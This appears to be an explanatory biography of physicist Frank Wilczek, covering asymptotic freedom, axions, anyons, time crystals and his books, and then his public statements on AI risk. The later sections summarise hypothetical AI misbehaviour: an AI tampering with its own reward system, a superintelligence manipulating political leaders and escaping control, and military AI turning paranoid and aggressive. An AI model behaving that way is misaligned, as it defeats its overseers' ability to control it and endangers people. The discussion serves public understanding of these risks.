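# Frank Wilczek: a physicist's career and his public statements on artificial intelligence

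## How did Wilczek come to physics, and what did he discover?

Frank Wilczek (born 1951) is an American theoretical physicist who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the strong interaction that he did as a graduate student in the early 1970s. The strong interaction is the force that binds quarks into protons and neutrons, and binds these into atomic nuclei. Wilczek is mentioned in discussions of AI because in 2014 he, Stephen Hawking and two other scientists published a widely read warning about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks.

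### From Queens to Princeton

Wilczek grew up in Queens, New York, where his father worked in electronics and took night classes. In *Frank Wilczek*, the short autobiography he wrote for the Nobel Foundation, he remembers an apartment full of old radios, early televisions and his father's textbooks. He could buy any book he liked, and his father paid half if he approved of it, Wilczek told Panos Charitos in *Frank Wilczek in Conversation*, a late 2025 interview for a newsletter of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The approved books included cheap reprints of Einstein and Hermann Weyl. The local public schools were big enough to run advanced classes, and in 1967 Wilczek came fourth in a national science competition with a project on group theory, the mathematics of symmetry.

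Wilczek entered the University of Chicago at fifteen, but he did not go there to become a physicist (Zierler, 2020, *Oral history interview with Frank Wilczek*). In *Frank Wilczek* (Moran, 2011), an interview for MIT's history project, he recalls being torn between mathematical logic, physics and the question of how minds work. The mind was probably what he most wanted to study, so he tried some laboratory work on brains. The cathode ray tube malfunctioned, nothing he hooked up worked, and he kept thinking about the mathematics he could have been learning instead. Even as an undergraduate, he could see that the theory of the subject lacked the structure for mathematical treatment, and he compared its state to that of physics in the 16th century.

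He majored in mathematics more or less by elimination, because it required no laboratory work and he could finish quickly. It also left him time, he told Charitos in a 2025 interview about AI, for philosophy, logic and "what we'd now call computer science". His Nobel autobiography, written about ten years before his first well-known statement on AI, also mentions a passing interest in brain science at Chicago, which makes it less likely that he was reading a later interest back into his student years. He told Moran that MIT's offer in 2000 attracted him partly because he still dreamed of understanding how the mind works.

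In his last term at Chicago, Wilczek took a course from Peter Freund on the use of symmetry and group theory in physics. Freund taught it with enthusiasm, and Wilczek remembered the material. He took his bachelor's degree in 1970, at nineteen, and went to Princeton as a graduate student in mathematics. He told Charitos he did so "under false pretences", because he had no wish to stay in pure mathematics. For about two years he moved between seminars in physics, biology and philosophy, still hoping to understand the mind scientifically. It helped that Princeton's mathematics and physics buildings are connected. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he left mathematics with a master's degree in 1972.

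A course on quantum field theory drew him to physics. It was taught by David Gross, a forceful professor of about thirty. Wilczek was a little intimidated at first, so he worked very hard on the homework. Once that had got Gross's attention, Wilczek explained his situation, and they began working together almost at once. He finished his doctorate in physics under Gross in 1974, a year after the result that established both their reputations.

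### Two things that did not add up

In the early 1970s, physicists had no accepted theory of the strong interaction. Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig had proposed in 1964 that protons, neutrons and dozens of related particles were made of quarks. The proposal gave physicists a neat way to classify those particles, but nobody had ever isolated a quark, and many physicists doubted that quarks were real.

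In 1967, experiments began at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) that fired electrons into protons hard enough to probe the inside. The theorist James Bjorken had predicted that at high energies the results would depend only on one ratio, built from the momentum and the energy that the electron gives up, a behavior physicists call "scaling". Normally one would expect the results to depend on the two quantities separately. Scaling is roughly what one should see if the electron is bouncing off hard points that hardly interact with each other, because a point has no size and looks the same at any magnification. The data agreed with Bjorken's prediction.

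Wilczek explains why this was a puzzle in *Asymptotic Freedom*, his Nobel lecture of December 2004. An electric charge gives off light when it is jerked, and a stronger force should produce stronger radiation. A quark, subject to the most powerful force in nature, should therefore radiate a lot of energy when struck and quickly slow down. Instead, struck quarks seemed to coast as if they were free, yet no blow ever knocked one out of the proton.

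The other trouble was in quantum field theory itself, the framework that combines quantum mechanics with special relativity. In quantum field theory, empty space is full of "virtual" particles, which appear in pairs and vanish again, and it responds to an electric charge much as a material would. Virtual particles of the opposite charge crowd a little closer to the charge. This effect, called screening, makes the charge look weaker from a distance than it is. As a probe gets closer, it passes through more of the screening cloud, and the charge it meets keeps growing. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau concluded that it grows without limit. If the charge at the centre is instead assumed to be finite, the cloud cancels it completely and no force remains.

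Physicists could tolerate this in electromagnetism, because the force is weak and the trouble appears only at extremely short distances. That reasoning did not apply to the strong interaction. Landau thought he had refuted quantum field theory. In *Asymptotic Freedom*, the text of an earlier lecture, Wilczek (1996) recalls that by the 1960s, using the theory for the strong interaction was "in rather poor taste".

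In 1970 Kurt Symanzik argued that scaling requires a theory in which the force weakens at short distance. This gave physicists at least a description of the theory they needed. The beta function, the rate at which the strength of a force changes with energy, is negative in such a theory, but it was positive in every well-behaved theory that anyone had checked.

### The calculation

Gross recalled in Physics Today's *Physics Nobel Prize Goes to Gross, Politzer and Wilczek* that at the end of 1972 he meant to prove that no field theory could explain the SLAC results. Within a few months he and Sidney Coleman of Harvard had ruled out most of the candidates. One difficult class remained, the non-abelian gauge theories, which Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills had invented in 1954. These theories generalise electromagnetism by replacing its one kind of charge with several, with a complete symmetry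 among them, and its one photon with a family of force-carrying particles.

Wilczek came to the same theories with a different question. The Nobel lecture presents both paradoxes as his and Gross's motivation, but in interviews he says he was not thinking mainly about the strong interaction. He wanted to know how the weak force, which is responsible for some kinds of radioactivity, behaves at high energy, and whether the new theories of it suffered from Landau's disease. This was a concrete thesis problem but a messy one, because the methods were new and it was easy to write down expressions with no physical meaning. He worked through it in several independent ways, not trusting any one of them alone, and Coleman pressed him to keep checking the algebra. He told Charitos that late one night in Princeton's physics building, the different methods finally all showed that the force got weaker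 at shorter distances.

Wilczek says Coleman named the effect asymptotic freedom, because quarks come ever closer to being free as the distance between them shrinks or the energy of their collisions rises. David Politzer, a graduate student at Harvard, independently did the same calculation and got the same answer. *Physical Review Letters* received the two papers less than a week apart and printed them one after the other in 1973.

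Gross, Wilczek and Politzer were not quite the first to see the negative sign. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Asymptotic Freedom and Quantum ChromoDynamics* (2004), the Dutch theorist Gerard 't Hooft wrote the correct result on the board at a conference in Marseille in the summer of 1972, after Symanzik urged him to report it. Neither of them took it further, and hardly anyone else heard of it. The three physicists therefore deserve credit for recognizing in their 1973 papers how the result could be used, as well as for calculating it.

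Gross and Wilczek (1973) make that part of the argument most clearly in the longer paper that followed in July, *Asymptotically Free Gauge Theories*. They reason that scaling can occur only if the strength of the force falls to zero at high energy. By then Coleman and Gross had completed their survey, *Price of asymptotic freedom* (1973), which showed that no theory physicists know how to make sense of can do this without non-abelian gauge fields. Theories with such fields can, so if the experiments and the method are taken at face value, there is "probably, no other choice". Within weeks of the calculation, Gross and Wilczek had a particular theory in mind. Three quarks must be able to combine so that their charges cancel, which points to three kinds of charge, called colours, and eight force carriers, the gluons. The result is quantum chromodynamics (QCD), still the accepted theory of the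 strong interaction.

In the July paper, Gross and Wilczek acknowledged that they did not know how gluons could acquire mass. Mass seemed necessary because the strong interaction has a short range, while a massless carrier normally produces a long-range force. They also suggested that gluons might have no mass and that the force might become so strong at long distances that no coloured particle could escape alone, which is the view physicists hold today.

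### Why gluons reverse the screening

Unlike photons, which carry no electric charge, gluons carry colour charge, the property they act on. The virtual gluons around a quark therefore respond to its charge as well as transmitting the force, and they add to that charge. In his Nobel lecture, Wilczek compares the result to a thundercloud that thickens with distance from its source. The quark at the centre has only a small charge of its own, and most of the force felt farther away comes from the cloud.

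This explains the SLAC puzzle. A hard blow knocks the quark loose from its weakly attached cloud, and for a short while the quark moves almost as if the strong interaction did not affect it. A new cloud then forms around it without much radiation. The same explanation also suggests why no one finds a quark alone, since the cloud around an isolated quark would keep growing and require unlimited energy. The clouds cancel when a quark is next to an antiquark or in a suitable group of three quarks.

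In 1973 the calculation showed that gluons add to the charge while other particles screen it, but nobody could explain why. A later explanation, which Wilczek credits mainly to N. K. Nielsen and R. J. Hughes, uses magnetism. In a theory that obeys relativity, the electric and magnetic responses of empty space are linked, so space that screens charge must weaken magnetic fields, and space that strengthens magnetic fields must add to charge. The orbital motion of charged particles opposes a magnetic field, while their spins line up with it and reinforce it. Gluons have twice the spin of quarks, which makes their spin effect four times as large, and for gluons this effect is twelve times the orbital one. For quarks it is three times the orbital one, but the quantum rules for particles of their type reverse the sign of the whole contribution, so quarks screen charge.

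The outcome fits in one line. Write α for the strength of the strong interaction. If its value is known at some energy M, its value at another energy Q is approximately given by

1/α(Q) = 1/α(M) + (b/2π) ln(Q/M), with b = 11 − 2n/3,

where ln is the natural logarithm and n is the number of kinds of quark light enough to matter at those energies. (The lecture notes *Non-abelian gauge theory* have the version for any number N of colours, in which 11N/3 replaces the 11.) The 11 comes from the gluons: it is the 12 from their spins minus the 1 from their orbital motion. Each kind of quark takes away two thirds. As long as b is positive, 1/α rises with energy and the force weakens. With 16 kinds of quark b is still 1/3. With 17 it is −1/3, and asymptotic freedom is gone. Physicists know of six.

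Energies here are in GeV, billions of electronvolts; the mass of a proton corresponds to just under 1 GeV. Experiments put α at about 0.118 at 91 GeV, with an uncertainty below one per cent, so the starting value of 1/α is 8.47. Five kinds of quark count at that energy, so b = 11 − 10/3 = 7.67 and b/2π = 1.22. At 10 GeV, ln(10/91) is −2.21, which lowers 1/α by 2.70 to 5.78, so α is about 0.173. At 1,000 GeV, 1/α is 2.92 above its starting value, at 11.40, so α is about 0.088. The force loses about half its strength over this hundredfold range of energy, a gradual change that was hard to measure with the accelerators of 1973.

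The formula is the first term of a longer calculation. With the further terms included, the measured value at 91 GeV corresponds to about 0.178 at 10 GeV, so the formula's result there is about three per cent too low. At 1,000 GeV the formula omits both the further terms and the sixth quark, which matters at that energy, but the two errors nearly cancel, so the result is close to that of the longer calculation. Measurements across this range agree with the longer calculation within their errors. Well below 1 GeV the formula is useless, because α becomes large and the approximation behind it fails. This is also why asymptotic freedom by itself does not prove that quarks stay confined.

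### Thirty years to Stockholm

Wilczek thought at once that the work deserved a Nobel Prize if it was right. The early evidence was very thin, he told Moran, and some of it contradicted the theory, whose clean predictions applied to energies that the machines of the day could not reach. Some distinguished physicists were unconvinced. *Addicted to Flavour* (2026), a particle physicist's memoir, describes the Nobel laureate T. D. Lee interrupting a lecture on the subject at the Niels Bohr Institute after about five minutes. Lee called it nonsense to apply asymptotic freedom at the energies of actual experiments, when the theory strictly describes a limit at infinite energy. His objection was fair, and answering it required calculating how far real measurements should depart from the limit, and then checking.

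By the end of the 1970s, evidence had begun to support those predicted departures. The most vivid evidence came in the 1990s from CERN's Large Electron Positron collider (LEP), which smashed electrons into their antiparticles. Some of these collisions produce a quark and an antiquark, which fly apart and each turn into a narrow spray of ordinary particles called a jet. Because the force is weak at high energy, a quark only occasionally emits a gluon with enough energy to form its own jet. In his Nobel lecture, Wilczek says that about 10 per cent of these events have three jets and roughly 1 per cent have four. QCD predicts these proportions, the angles between the jets and how the pattern changes with energy, all from the single number α. Values of α from many quite different experiments also fell with energy along the predicted curve.

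Computer calculations tested QCD in a different way. At low energies the short formula fails, but physicists can solve the equations of QCD numerically on a grid of points in space and time, and the masses they calculate for the proton and related particles match the measured ones well. According to Wilczek, these calculations also show that at least 90 per cent of the mass of ordinary matter is the energy of quarks and gluons that have little or no mass themselves. It amused him that an enormous machine needs months to calculate what a single proton does in about 10⁻²⁴ seconds, and he took this as a hint that much more efficient ways to compute may exist.

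Wilczek told Charitos that he could only speculate about why the prize took until 2004. He said that Nobel committees are cautious, and that he and Gross had claimed to have *the* theory of the strong interaction, a claim that in his view became airtight only with LEP. He also thought that the SLAC experimenters, who won in 1990, had to come first, as did 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman, who won in 1999 and whose mathematics the calculation relied on. His explanation seems plausible, though he did not attend the committee's deliberations.

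On 5 October 2004 the Academy announced that Gross, Politzer and Wilczek would share the physics prize "for the discovery of asymptotic freedom in the theory of the strong interaction". For several years Wilczek had slept badly before each year's announcement, and he took the call dripping wet from the shower. He told Moran that he mostly felt relief. He received more invitations to lecture and write for the public than he could handle, and for a couple of years they crowded out much of his research. In the same interview, he said that whatever a laureate says is "taken maybe more seriously than it should be", although he added that the people who make pronouncements for a living are not necessarily qualified either.

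## What did he do after 1973, and how did he become a public writer?

### From Princeton to Shanghai

Wilczek stayed at Princeton after his doctorate. According to his CV, he started as an instructor in January 1974 and was a full professor by July 1980, at 29. He spent 1976–77 as a visitor at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research institute in the same town.

Around the start of 1981 he moved to the University of California at Santa Barbara. Wilczek's page at MIT describes him as the first permanent member of its Institute for Theoretical Physics (now the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics), which the National Science Foundation funds to bring visiting physicists together for long stays. In 1982 he won a MacArthur Fellowship, which provided five years of funding without conditions, from a programme then a year old. He returned to the Institute for Advanced Study as a professor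 in January 1989 and left for MIT in September 2000.

After the Nobel Prize, his appointments began to overlap. He and his wife, the writer Betsy Devine, came to Stockholm in 2008, and a Swedish research grant let them spend part of each year there, according to Stockholm University's *Frank's curiosity has earned him the Nobel Prize and several fruitful collaborations*. He became a professor at the university in May 2016. That July, Arizona State University, where he had been a visiting professor since 2010, gave him a regular professorship. He told ASU News (2016) that he would lecture to advanced students on "basically what I'm working on".

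The Wilczek Quantum Center opened in Hangzhou, China, in the autumn of 2014 and later moved to Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The center's job notice *Postdoctoral Researcher* (2025) lists it at a Shanghai institute of the University of Science and Technology of China. In September 2017 Wilczek became founding director of the Tsung-Dao Lee Institute at Jiao Tong. The institute is named after T. D. Lee, who had once dismissed the early applications of asymptotic freedom.

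As of 2026, Wilczek's Arizona State profile lists him as Wager Professor of Physics there, emeritus at MIT, a professor at Stockholm, and Chief Scientist of both the Lee Institute and the Wilczek Quantum Center. It is unclear how active he still is at Stockholm. His latest Swedish Research Council grant ran to December 2025, and Stockholm University's *Research group Quantum Frontiers* lists no members for his group, but the summer school he organises still met near Stockholm in June 2026.

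### The axion

Physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed Wilczek for the Preposterous Universe podcast episode *Frank Wilczek on the Present and Future of Fundamental Physics*, says Wilczek worries that fundamental physics has drifted away from experiment. Wilczek's own best-known later ideas have led to much experimental work, including a search for the axion that has gone on for more than forty years.

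The idea of the axion comes from a gap in QCD. Its equations allow one more term, whose size depends on an angle that physicists call θ. If θ were an ordinary-sized number, the strong interaction would work differently forwards and backwards in time. A neutron would also have a slight positive charge towards one end and a slight negative charge towards the other. Experimenters have looked for this separation of charge for decades without finding it, which means that θ is at most about one ten-billionth. QCD doesn't explain why θ is so small.

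In 1977 Roberto Peccei and Helen Quinn suggested that θ is a field, which can vary from place to place and over time, rather than a fixed number. The field's energy is lowest where θ is zero, so it settles there. Wilczek and Steven Weinberg independently noticed that this implied a particle, because the field can also vibrate around zero, and in quantum theory a vibrating field means a particle. Weinberg called it the "Higglet". Wilczek had seen a laundry detergent called Axion in a supermarket and thought the name suited a particle that cleaned up a problem. Weinberg agreed to use it.

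Experiments soon ruled out the axion in its original form. Theorists then proposed versions that were far lighter and hardly interacted with anything, which seemed to put them beyond the reach of experiments. In 1983 Wilczek, John Preskill and Mark Wise, along with two other groups, calculated that the early universe could have produced enough of these light axions to account for dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity helps hold galaxies together. This gave physicists a second reason to think axions might exist, independent of the original one.

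Nobody has detected an axion. In 2020 a detector in Italy recorded a surplus of events that axions from the Sun might have explained, but a more sensitive successor recorded no surplus in 2022. Wilczek takes part in the search himself, through an experiment called ALPHA. In a strong magnetic field an axion should occasionally turn into a photon whose frequency depends on the axion's mass. Since no one knows the mass, experimenters have to work through the possible frequencies. ALPHA's design uses an array of thin wires, whose spacing sets the frequency to which it responds. Wilczek's CV lists a related Swedish grant from 2022, "Tuning Into Dark Matter", worth 27.5 million kronor over five years. He gave four lectures on the axion at Arizona State in the spring of 2026, and the summary on his website still describes the search as ongoing.

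### Anyons

Quantum theory sorts particles into two families, bosons and fermions, according to what happens when two identical ones change places. The swap multiplies the pair's wave function, its mathematical description, by a factor e^(iφ). For bosons, such as photons, φ is 0 and the wave function stays the same. For fermions, such as electrons, φ is π and the wave function changes sign.

There are only two families because of geometry. If two particles change places twice, each is back where it started, and relative to one particle, the other has travelled once around it. In three dimensions you can lift that loop over the particle and shrink it to nothing, so two exchanges must be equivalent to none. The factor for one exchange, multiplied by itself, must then equal 1, so it can only be +1 or −1. On a flat surface you can't lift the loop over the particle, so the argument fails and φ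 can have any value.

Jon Leinaas and Jan Myrheim in Oslo worked this out in 1977. Wilczek reached the same idea independently in 1982 and named the particles anyons, because anything goes. That same year, Daniel Tsui and Horst Störmer discovered the fractional quantum Hall effect, without which the idea might have remained a curiosity about imaginary flat worlds. In a very thin layer of electrons at low temperature in a strong magnetic field, the electrons act together so that the current seems to come in fractions of an electron's charge. In 1984 Wilczek, Daniel Arovas and Robert Schrieffer calculated that these fractional charges are anyons. They are patterns in the motion of many electrons, so they cannot exist alone in empty space.

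Direct evidence came only in 2020. A group in Paris collided beams of the fractional charges at a narrow junction. Fermions would have left by separate exits, but the charges bunched together to the degree that theory predicts for φ = π/3. A few months later a group at Purdue University sent the charges around a loop and saw the signal jump whenever the number of anyons inside it changed. Other groups have since seen the same behaviour, some in graphene, so the existence of this kind of anyon is no longer seriously in doubt. Some physicists hope to build quantum computers from a more complicated kind, but that is much less certain.

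### Time crystals

The atoms in a crystal sit at regular intervals, even though the laws of physics are the same everywhere in space. In 2012 Wilczek asked whether matter could form a similar pattern in time, with a system repeating a motion forever in its lowest energy state and with nothing driving it. His example was a ring of particles that attract each other and gather into a lump. When a magnetic field passes through the ring, the lump keeps circling. The system could not work as a perpetual motion machine, because a system in its lowest energy state has no energy to give away.

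The example turned out to be wrong. Patrick Bruno pointed out in 2013 that the ring has less energy when the lump stands still. Two years later Haruki Watanabe and Masaki Oshikawa proved that no system in equilibrium can be a time crystal, at least if the forces between its parts fall off quickly enough with distance.

The time crystals physicists have made since then differ from Wilczek's original idea because they need a supply of energy from outside. In 2017 a group at the University of Maryland, using a row of ions, and one at Harvard, using defects in diamond, reported systems that they struck with regular pulses and that returned to the same state only at every second pulse (the Harvard group also saw every third). The rhythm was unusual because it stayed at exactly two pulses even when the experimenters made the pulses slightly wrong. In 2022 physicists in Hamburg got closer to the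 original idea with a cloud of atoms that developed its own rhythm under a steady laser, without any pulses. In 2025 a team in Colorado made a version in liquid crystals that people can see. Many physicists now work on time crystals, but the kind Wilczek first described appears to be impossible.

### The books

Wilczek was writing for people outside his field long before the Nobel Prize brought him a much larger audience. *Longing for the Harmonies*, which he wrote with Devine, came out in 1988 and treats modern physics through its parallels with music. That year he also began a monthly column for *The Scientist* recommending recent articles, which he wrote until 1991. When the American Physical Society gave him its Lilienfeld Prize in 2003, it cited both his physics and his ability to "lecture and write with clarity, profundity, and enthusiasm."

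*Fantastic Realities* (2006) collects 49 of his shorter pieces, along with an account, partly by Devine, of the trip to Stockholm. *The Lightness of Being* (2008) makes a more unified argument, starting from QCD's explanation of mass and treating particles as disturbances in the medium people call empty space. Wilczek then argued that the forces of nature merge at very high energies. He expected the Large Hadron Collider at CERN to find the extra particles needed to make the numbers fit, but it has found none so far. His view of empty space has more experimental support. In 2026 Wilczek and his collaborators reported in *Nature* that niobium diselenide becomes superconducting at a higher temperature inside a small resonator, an effect they attribute to vacuum fluctuations.

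In *A Beautiful Question* (2015), Wilczek asks whether the world embodies beautiful ideas and answers yes. By beauty he mostly means symmetry, and laws that yield more than anyone put into them. In a newspaper article from the same year, *How new laws of physics can be used to recognize beauty*, he cites Heinrich Hertz, Einstein and Richard Feynman in support. Their accounts are good evidence of how discovery feels, but physicists who found a wrong theory beautiful are quoted less often.

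The book also deals with perception, which he wrote about in *The Multiverse Of Perception* (2015) for American public radio's science blog. The eye reduces the whole spectrum of visible light to three signals, so most of the information in it never reaches the brain. Wilczek holds patents on ways to extend human vision, and in 2018 he and the engineer Nathan Newman founded a workshop at Arizona State to build devices that do this, according to *Frank @ ASU* on his website.

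*Fundamentals* (2021) reduces what physics has learned to ten principles, with a chapter for each and some guesses about where the subject will go next. Wilczek argues that very few ingredients and laws are enough to produce everything there is. The last chapter is about complementarity, the idea that one thing may need several descriptions that cannot all be used at once. He also argued in *Scientific American* for applying this idea well beyond quantum physics, where it originated. In 2022, he won the Templeton Prize, which goes to people who use science to explore the deepest questions about the universe. ASU News' *ASU's Frank Wilczek receives 2022 Templeton Prize* (2022) puts its value at more than $1.3 million.

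### The columns

By then he had also been a newspaper columnist for several years. *Publications in the Wall Street Journal (Wilczek's Universe)*, a list on his website, begins with a July 2015 piece about a week in his life. The column became monthly in January 2016, and the list has 81 *Wall Street Journal* pieces up to August 2023. In October 2024 he started a series for the *South China Morning Post*, "Wilczek's Multiverse". The list includes five of those pieces and ends in March 2025, but the series continued with a tribute to Chen-Ning Yang, co-inventor of the theories behind QCD, after Yang died in October 2025.

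He wrote about mantis shrimps, amusement parks, Zeno's paradoxes and a subatomic approach to losing weight. He could also be discouraging about fashionable technology. The Quantum Insider's *Nobel Laureate* (2025) summarises a February 2025 column in which he explained that quantum computers break down easily because of the same complexity that lets them hold so much information, and called Google's newest chip a research experiment.

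Very little of this concerns minds or thinking machines. Judging by their titles, two of the 86 columns are about AI, and these opened the Hong Kong series on consecutive days. Another five are about the mind, the brain, cyborgs or machines that copy themselves, which brings the total to seven, or about 8 per cent. Titles are a crude guide, since a column called "Big data doesn't interpret itself" may well touch on AI, but even a generous count would leave far more columns about physics. None of the *Wall Street Journal* titles mentions AI, including those of the eight columns published in the months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

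He was almost certainly interested in artificial intelligence. As early as 1991 he shared a patent on a neural network that works as a memory, retrieving stored patterns, and he signed the 2014 warning about superintelligence more than a year before the first column on the list.

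## When and how did he begin to speak publicly about AI?

Before the 1991 patent, Wilczek had already published on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units. *Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks* (Baum and Wilczek, 1987) proposed a change to back propagation, a training method that adjusts the connections to shrink the gap between the network's output and the right answer. Baum and Wilczek suggested treating the outputs as probabilities and adjusting the connections to make the right answers as probable as possible. Developers train today's language models by much the same rule, but the paper was written for specialists.

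### Optimism before 2014

Wilczek was speaking publicly about machine intelligence by January 2009, five years before the warning he signed with Hawking. In *The Nobel Prize and After* (2009), an interview for the website Edge, he said he wanted to return to the question of how minds work and was reading a lot about it. He also thought quantum computers might lead to new kinds of intelligence. He was fascinated by the idea that a quantum mind would naturally think of an object as being in two contradictory states at once, which people struggle to do.

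In those years Edge also asked a large group of scientists and writers a question each year. For 2009 it asked what would change everything, and Wilczek (2009), in *Homesteading in Hilbert Space*, answered that supercomputers would soon match the capacity of human brains. After that, people, their machines or their "hybrid descendants" would design better minds, and so on "in an ascending spiral". Wilczek looked forward to this, which is close to what others call the singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and then improves very fast.

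His answer for 2011, *Hidden Layers*, explains neural networks to lay readers. The earliest networks connected input directly to output and couldn't learn to count circles in a picture. In the 1980s researchers realised that adding one or two hidden layers between input and output made networks far more capable. Wilczek was convinced that the idea of hidden layers captures something deep about how all minds work, including those of animals and aliens. He was tempted to call the question of how brains form new hidden layers the greatest unsolved problem in science. In *An E-Mail "Interview"* (2013), he told the Spanish journalist Daniel Arjona that machines already far outdid people in speed of thought and accuracy of memory. He expected higher forms of intelligence, designed "(at first)" by humans.

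In *Mind Versus Matter* (2014), Wilczek imagined an AI looking over her own blueprint and wanting a faster processor, a bigger memory and, above all, a more rewarding reward system. He presented that last wish as a happy prospect, but many AI safety researchers see it as a hazard, because a machine that can tamper with its own reward may stop doing the job the reward was for. Press reports listed by the Santa Fe Institute suggest that Edge had published the answers, including his, by 14 January 2014, about three months before the joint warning. None of these five pieces mentions a danger from AI.

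### The article with Hawking

Wilczek wrote the warning with Hawking, the Cambridge physicist; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. The Huffington Post published it as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* in April 2014, on the opening weekend of *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher. On 1 May the British newspaper The Independent printed a slightly different version as *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence...'*.

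The article begins with the film. The four write that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction, though tempting, could be the worst mistake in history. They point to self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and assistants such as Siri, and expect the coming decades to make these look minor. They see huge possible benefits, because everything civilisation has to offer comes from human intelligence and nobody can predict what people might do with much more of it. Ending war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list. They write that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last.

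The nearest dangers they name are weapons that choose their own targets and, somewhat later, economic upheaval. Looking further ahead, they write that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than those in a human brain. A machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design, as the mathematician Irving Good pointed out in 1965. Such a machine might outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and invent weapons that people can't understand. They expect the effect of AI to depend on who controls it in the short term, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

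The best-known passage compares AI to an alien civilisation that announces it will arrive in a few decades. Nobody would simply reply that we'll leave the lights on, but the four write that people are treating AI more or less this way. They complain that hardly anyone does serious research on the problem outside four non-profit institutes, and end by urging everyone to ask what they can do now. The Huffington Post version, as quoted in the blog post *We should take Skynet seriously*, adds that "everyone" means more than "scientists, industrialists and generals".

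The argument holds up well as a case for research, because it requires only that disaster is a real possibility and that very little is being done to prepare. It is weaker as a forecast. The point about particles shows that machines could outthink people, but not that anyone will build such machines soon. Self-improvement becomes explosive only if each step doesn't make the next one much harder, and the article doesn't discuss whether it would. The aliens also give a rough date of arrival, which nobody had for AI.

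Some readers who already worried about AI thought the article was thin on argument and valued it mainly for its signatories. Russell impressed them most, as the only one of the four who worked in AI. The University of Cambridge (2014) announced the article on a departmental website as a call for more research, noting that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all advised the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The article praises four institutes, including CSER and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that Tegmark had just co-founded to campaign on risks from AI and other technologies. The Independent's author notes mention neither connection. Readers might have wanted to know about both, though neither makes the article's complaint about neglected research wrong.

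Press coverage emphasized Hawking. The Independent's headline attributed the question about the film to him, although the line below it credited "a group of leading scientists", and the trade magazine Electronic Design used the headline *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*. By the end of the year Hawking had told the BBC that AI could end the human race, and people came to remember the joint article largely as his.

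It is unclear who drafted the article. Tegmark is the best guess, since he had already published a text that closely resembles it in content and style. Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* also describes the warnings from Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates around that time as responses to an initiative of Tegmark's. Wilczek may have written part of the article or only agreed to sign it. The sentence about particles sounds like Wilczek, but Tegmark is also a physicist and could equally have written it. The article is good evidence of what Wilczek was willing to endorse in 2014, but much weaker evidence of what he thought most important.

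### The Future of Life Institute

Wilczek was connected with FLI almost from the start. Tegmark and four others founded it in March 2014, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described Wilczek as a board member when it announced FLI's opening event, held at MIT on 24 May. At the event, he sat on a panel with two geneticists, an expert on technology and work, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The actor Alan Alda chaired the discussion, which covered personal genetics, AI and how scientists can argue for safe technology, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014).

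The board was probably FLI's scientific advisory board. Wikipedia's article *Future of Life Institute* listed him as one of the board's 14 members as of 2017, and a copy archived in March 2022 still did. It is unclear how long he stayed. His CV lists many boards, but not this one. FLI's profile of him was still online when FLI launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, but it gives only his post at MIT and no role at FLI.

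In January 2015 he signed FLI's first open letter on AI, along with more than 150 others, according to The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015). The letter called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and said AI systems "must do what we want them to do". An accompanying paper listed possible harms such as unemployment and inequality, and suggested that people might need to keep meaningful control over vehicles and weapons. The Register found the letter much more cheerful than Hawking's and Musk's own recent warnings.

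### His own fear: military machines

Wilczek's first known warning as sole author also dates from 2015, when Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. The first of his *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is that natural and artificial intelligence differ only in how they are made. The second is that AI is "not the product of an alien invasion" but of a particular human culture, whose values it reflects.

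Wilczek had compared AI to arriving aliens a year earlier, which makes this remark odd but not contradictory. The article used the aliens to make a point about preparation, while here he is talking about where a machine's values come from. The change of emphasis matters because, if the values come from the makers, what an AI will be like depends a good deal on who builds it and for what purpose.

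His third observation starts from the philosopher David Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions. By "passions" Hume meant, roughly, any motive that doesn't come from reasoning. Reasoning can work out how to satisfy these motives but can't create them. Wilczek thinks AI is likewise driven by incentives rather than abstract logic, so a very intelligent machine won't automatically be sensible or kind.

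This is why military AI alarms him most. The people who build an artificial soldier will want it to be alert to threats and good at fighting them. If those qualities go even slightly wrong, alertness becomes paranoia and fighting skill becomes aggression, and researchers could find that they have made armies of "powerful, clever, vicious paranoiacs". He grants that a powerful AI's incentives might go wrong in many other ways, but he considers this the most plausible one because militaries have vast resources, invest heavily in AI and feel compelled to compete with one another. He adds that militaries themselves anticipate threats and prepare to combat them.

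One objection to Wilczek's argument is that armies want weapons they can control, and a commander has strong reasons to avoid one that starts fights on its own. Competition could still push armies to use systems before testing them properly, which is probably the strongest part of his case. He offers no remedy beyond a general appeal for "careful restraint and tact".

He did suggest remedies in a talk to a study group at Arizona State University's Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law, where lawyers, scientists and businesspeople met over dinner to discuss predictions of doom. The only detailed account is the college's undated blog post, *We are They. They are Us*. The talk seems most likely to have taken place in spring 2015, though a later spring is possible. The post's title combines two headings from his 2015 Edge answer, and the group planned to discuss Thomas Piketty's predictions about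 inequality, which had become famous in 2014.

Wilczek told the group that he worried about "malignant AI", especially militarised AI, including private AI armies that might one day take over the world. He suggested international standards, civilian review of military AI programmes, compulsory weaknesses in AI systems to limit what they can do, and a ban on secret research. He thought openness was the most promising approach, because he believed most people are good and will keep the few bad ones in check if they can see what is going on. He said openness had worked fairly well in computer security, despite some glitches.

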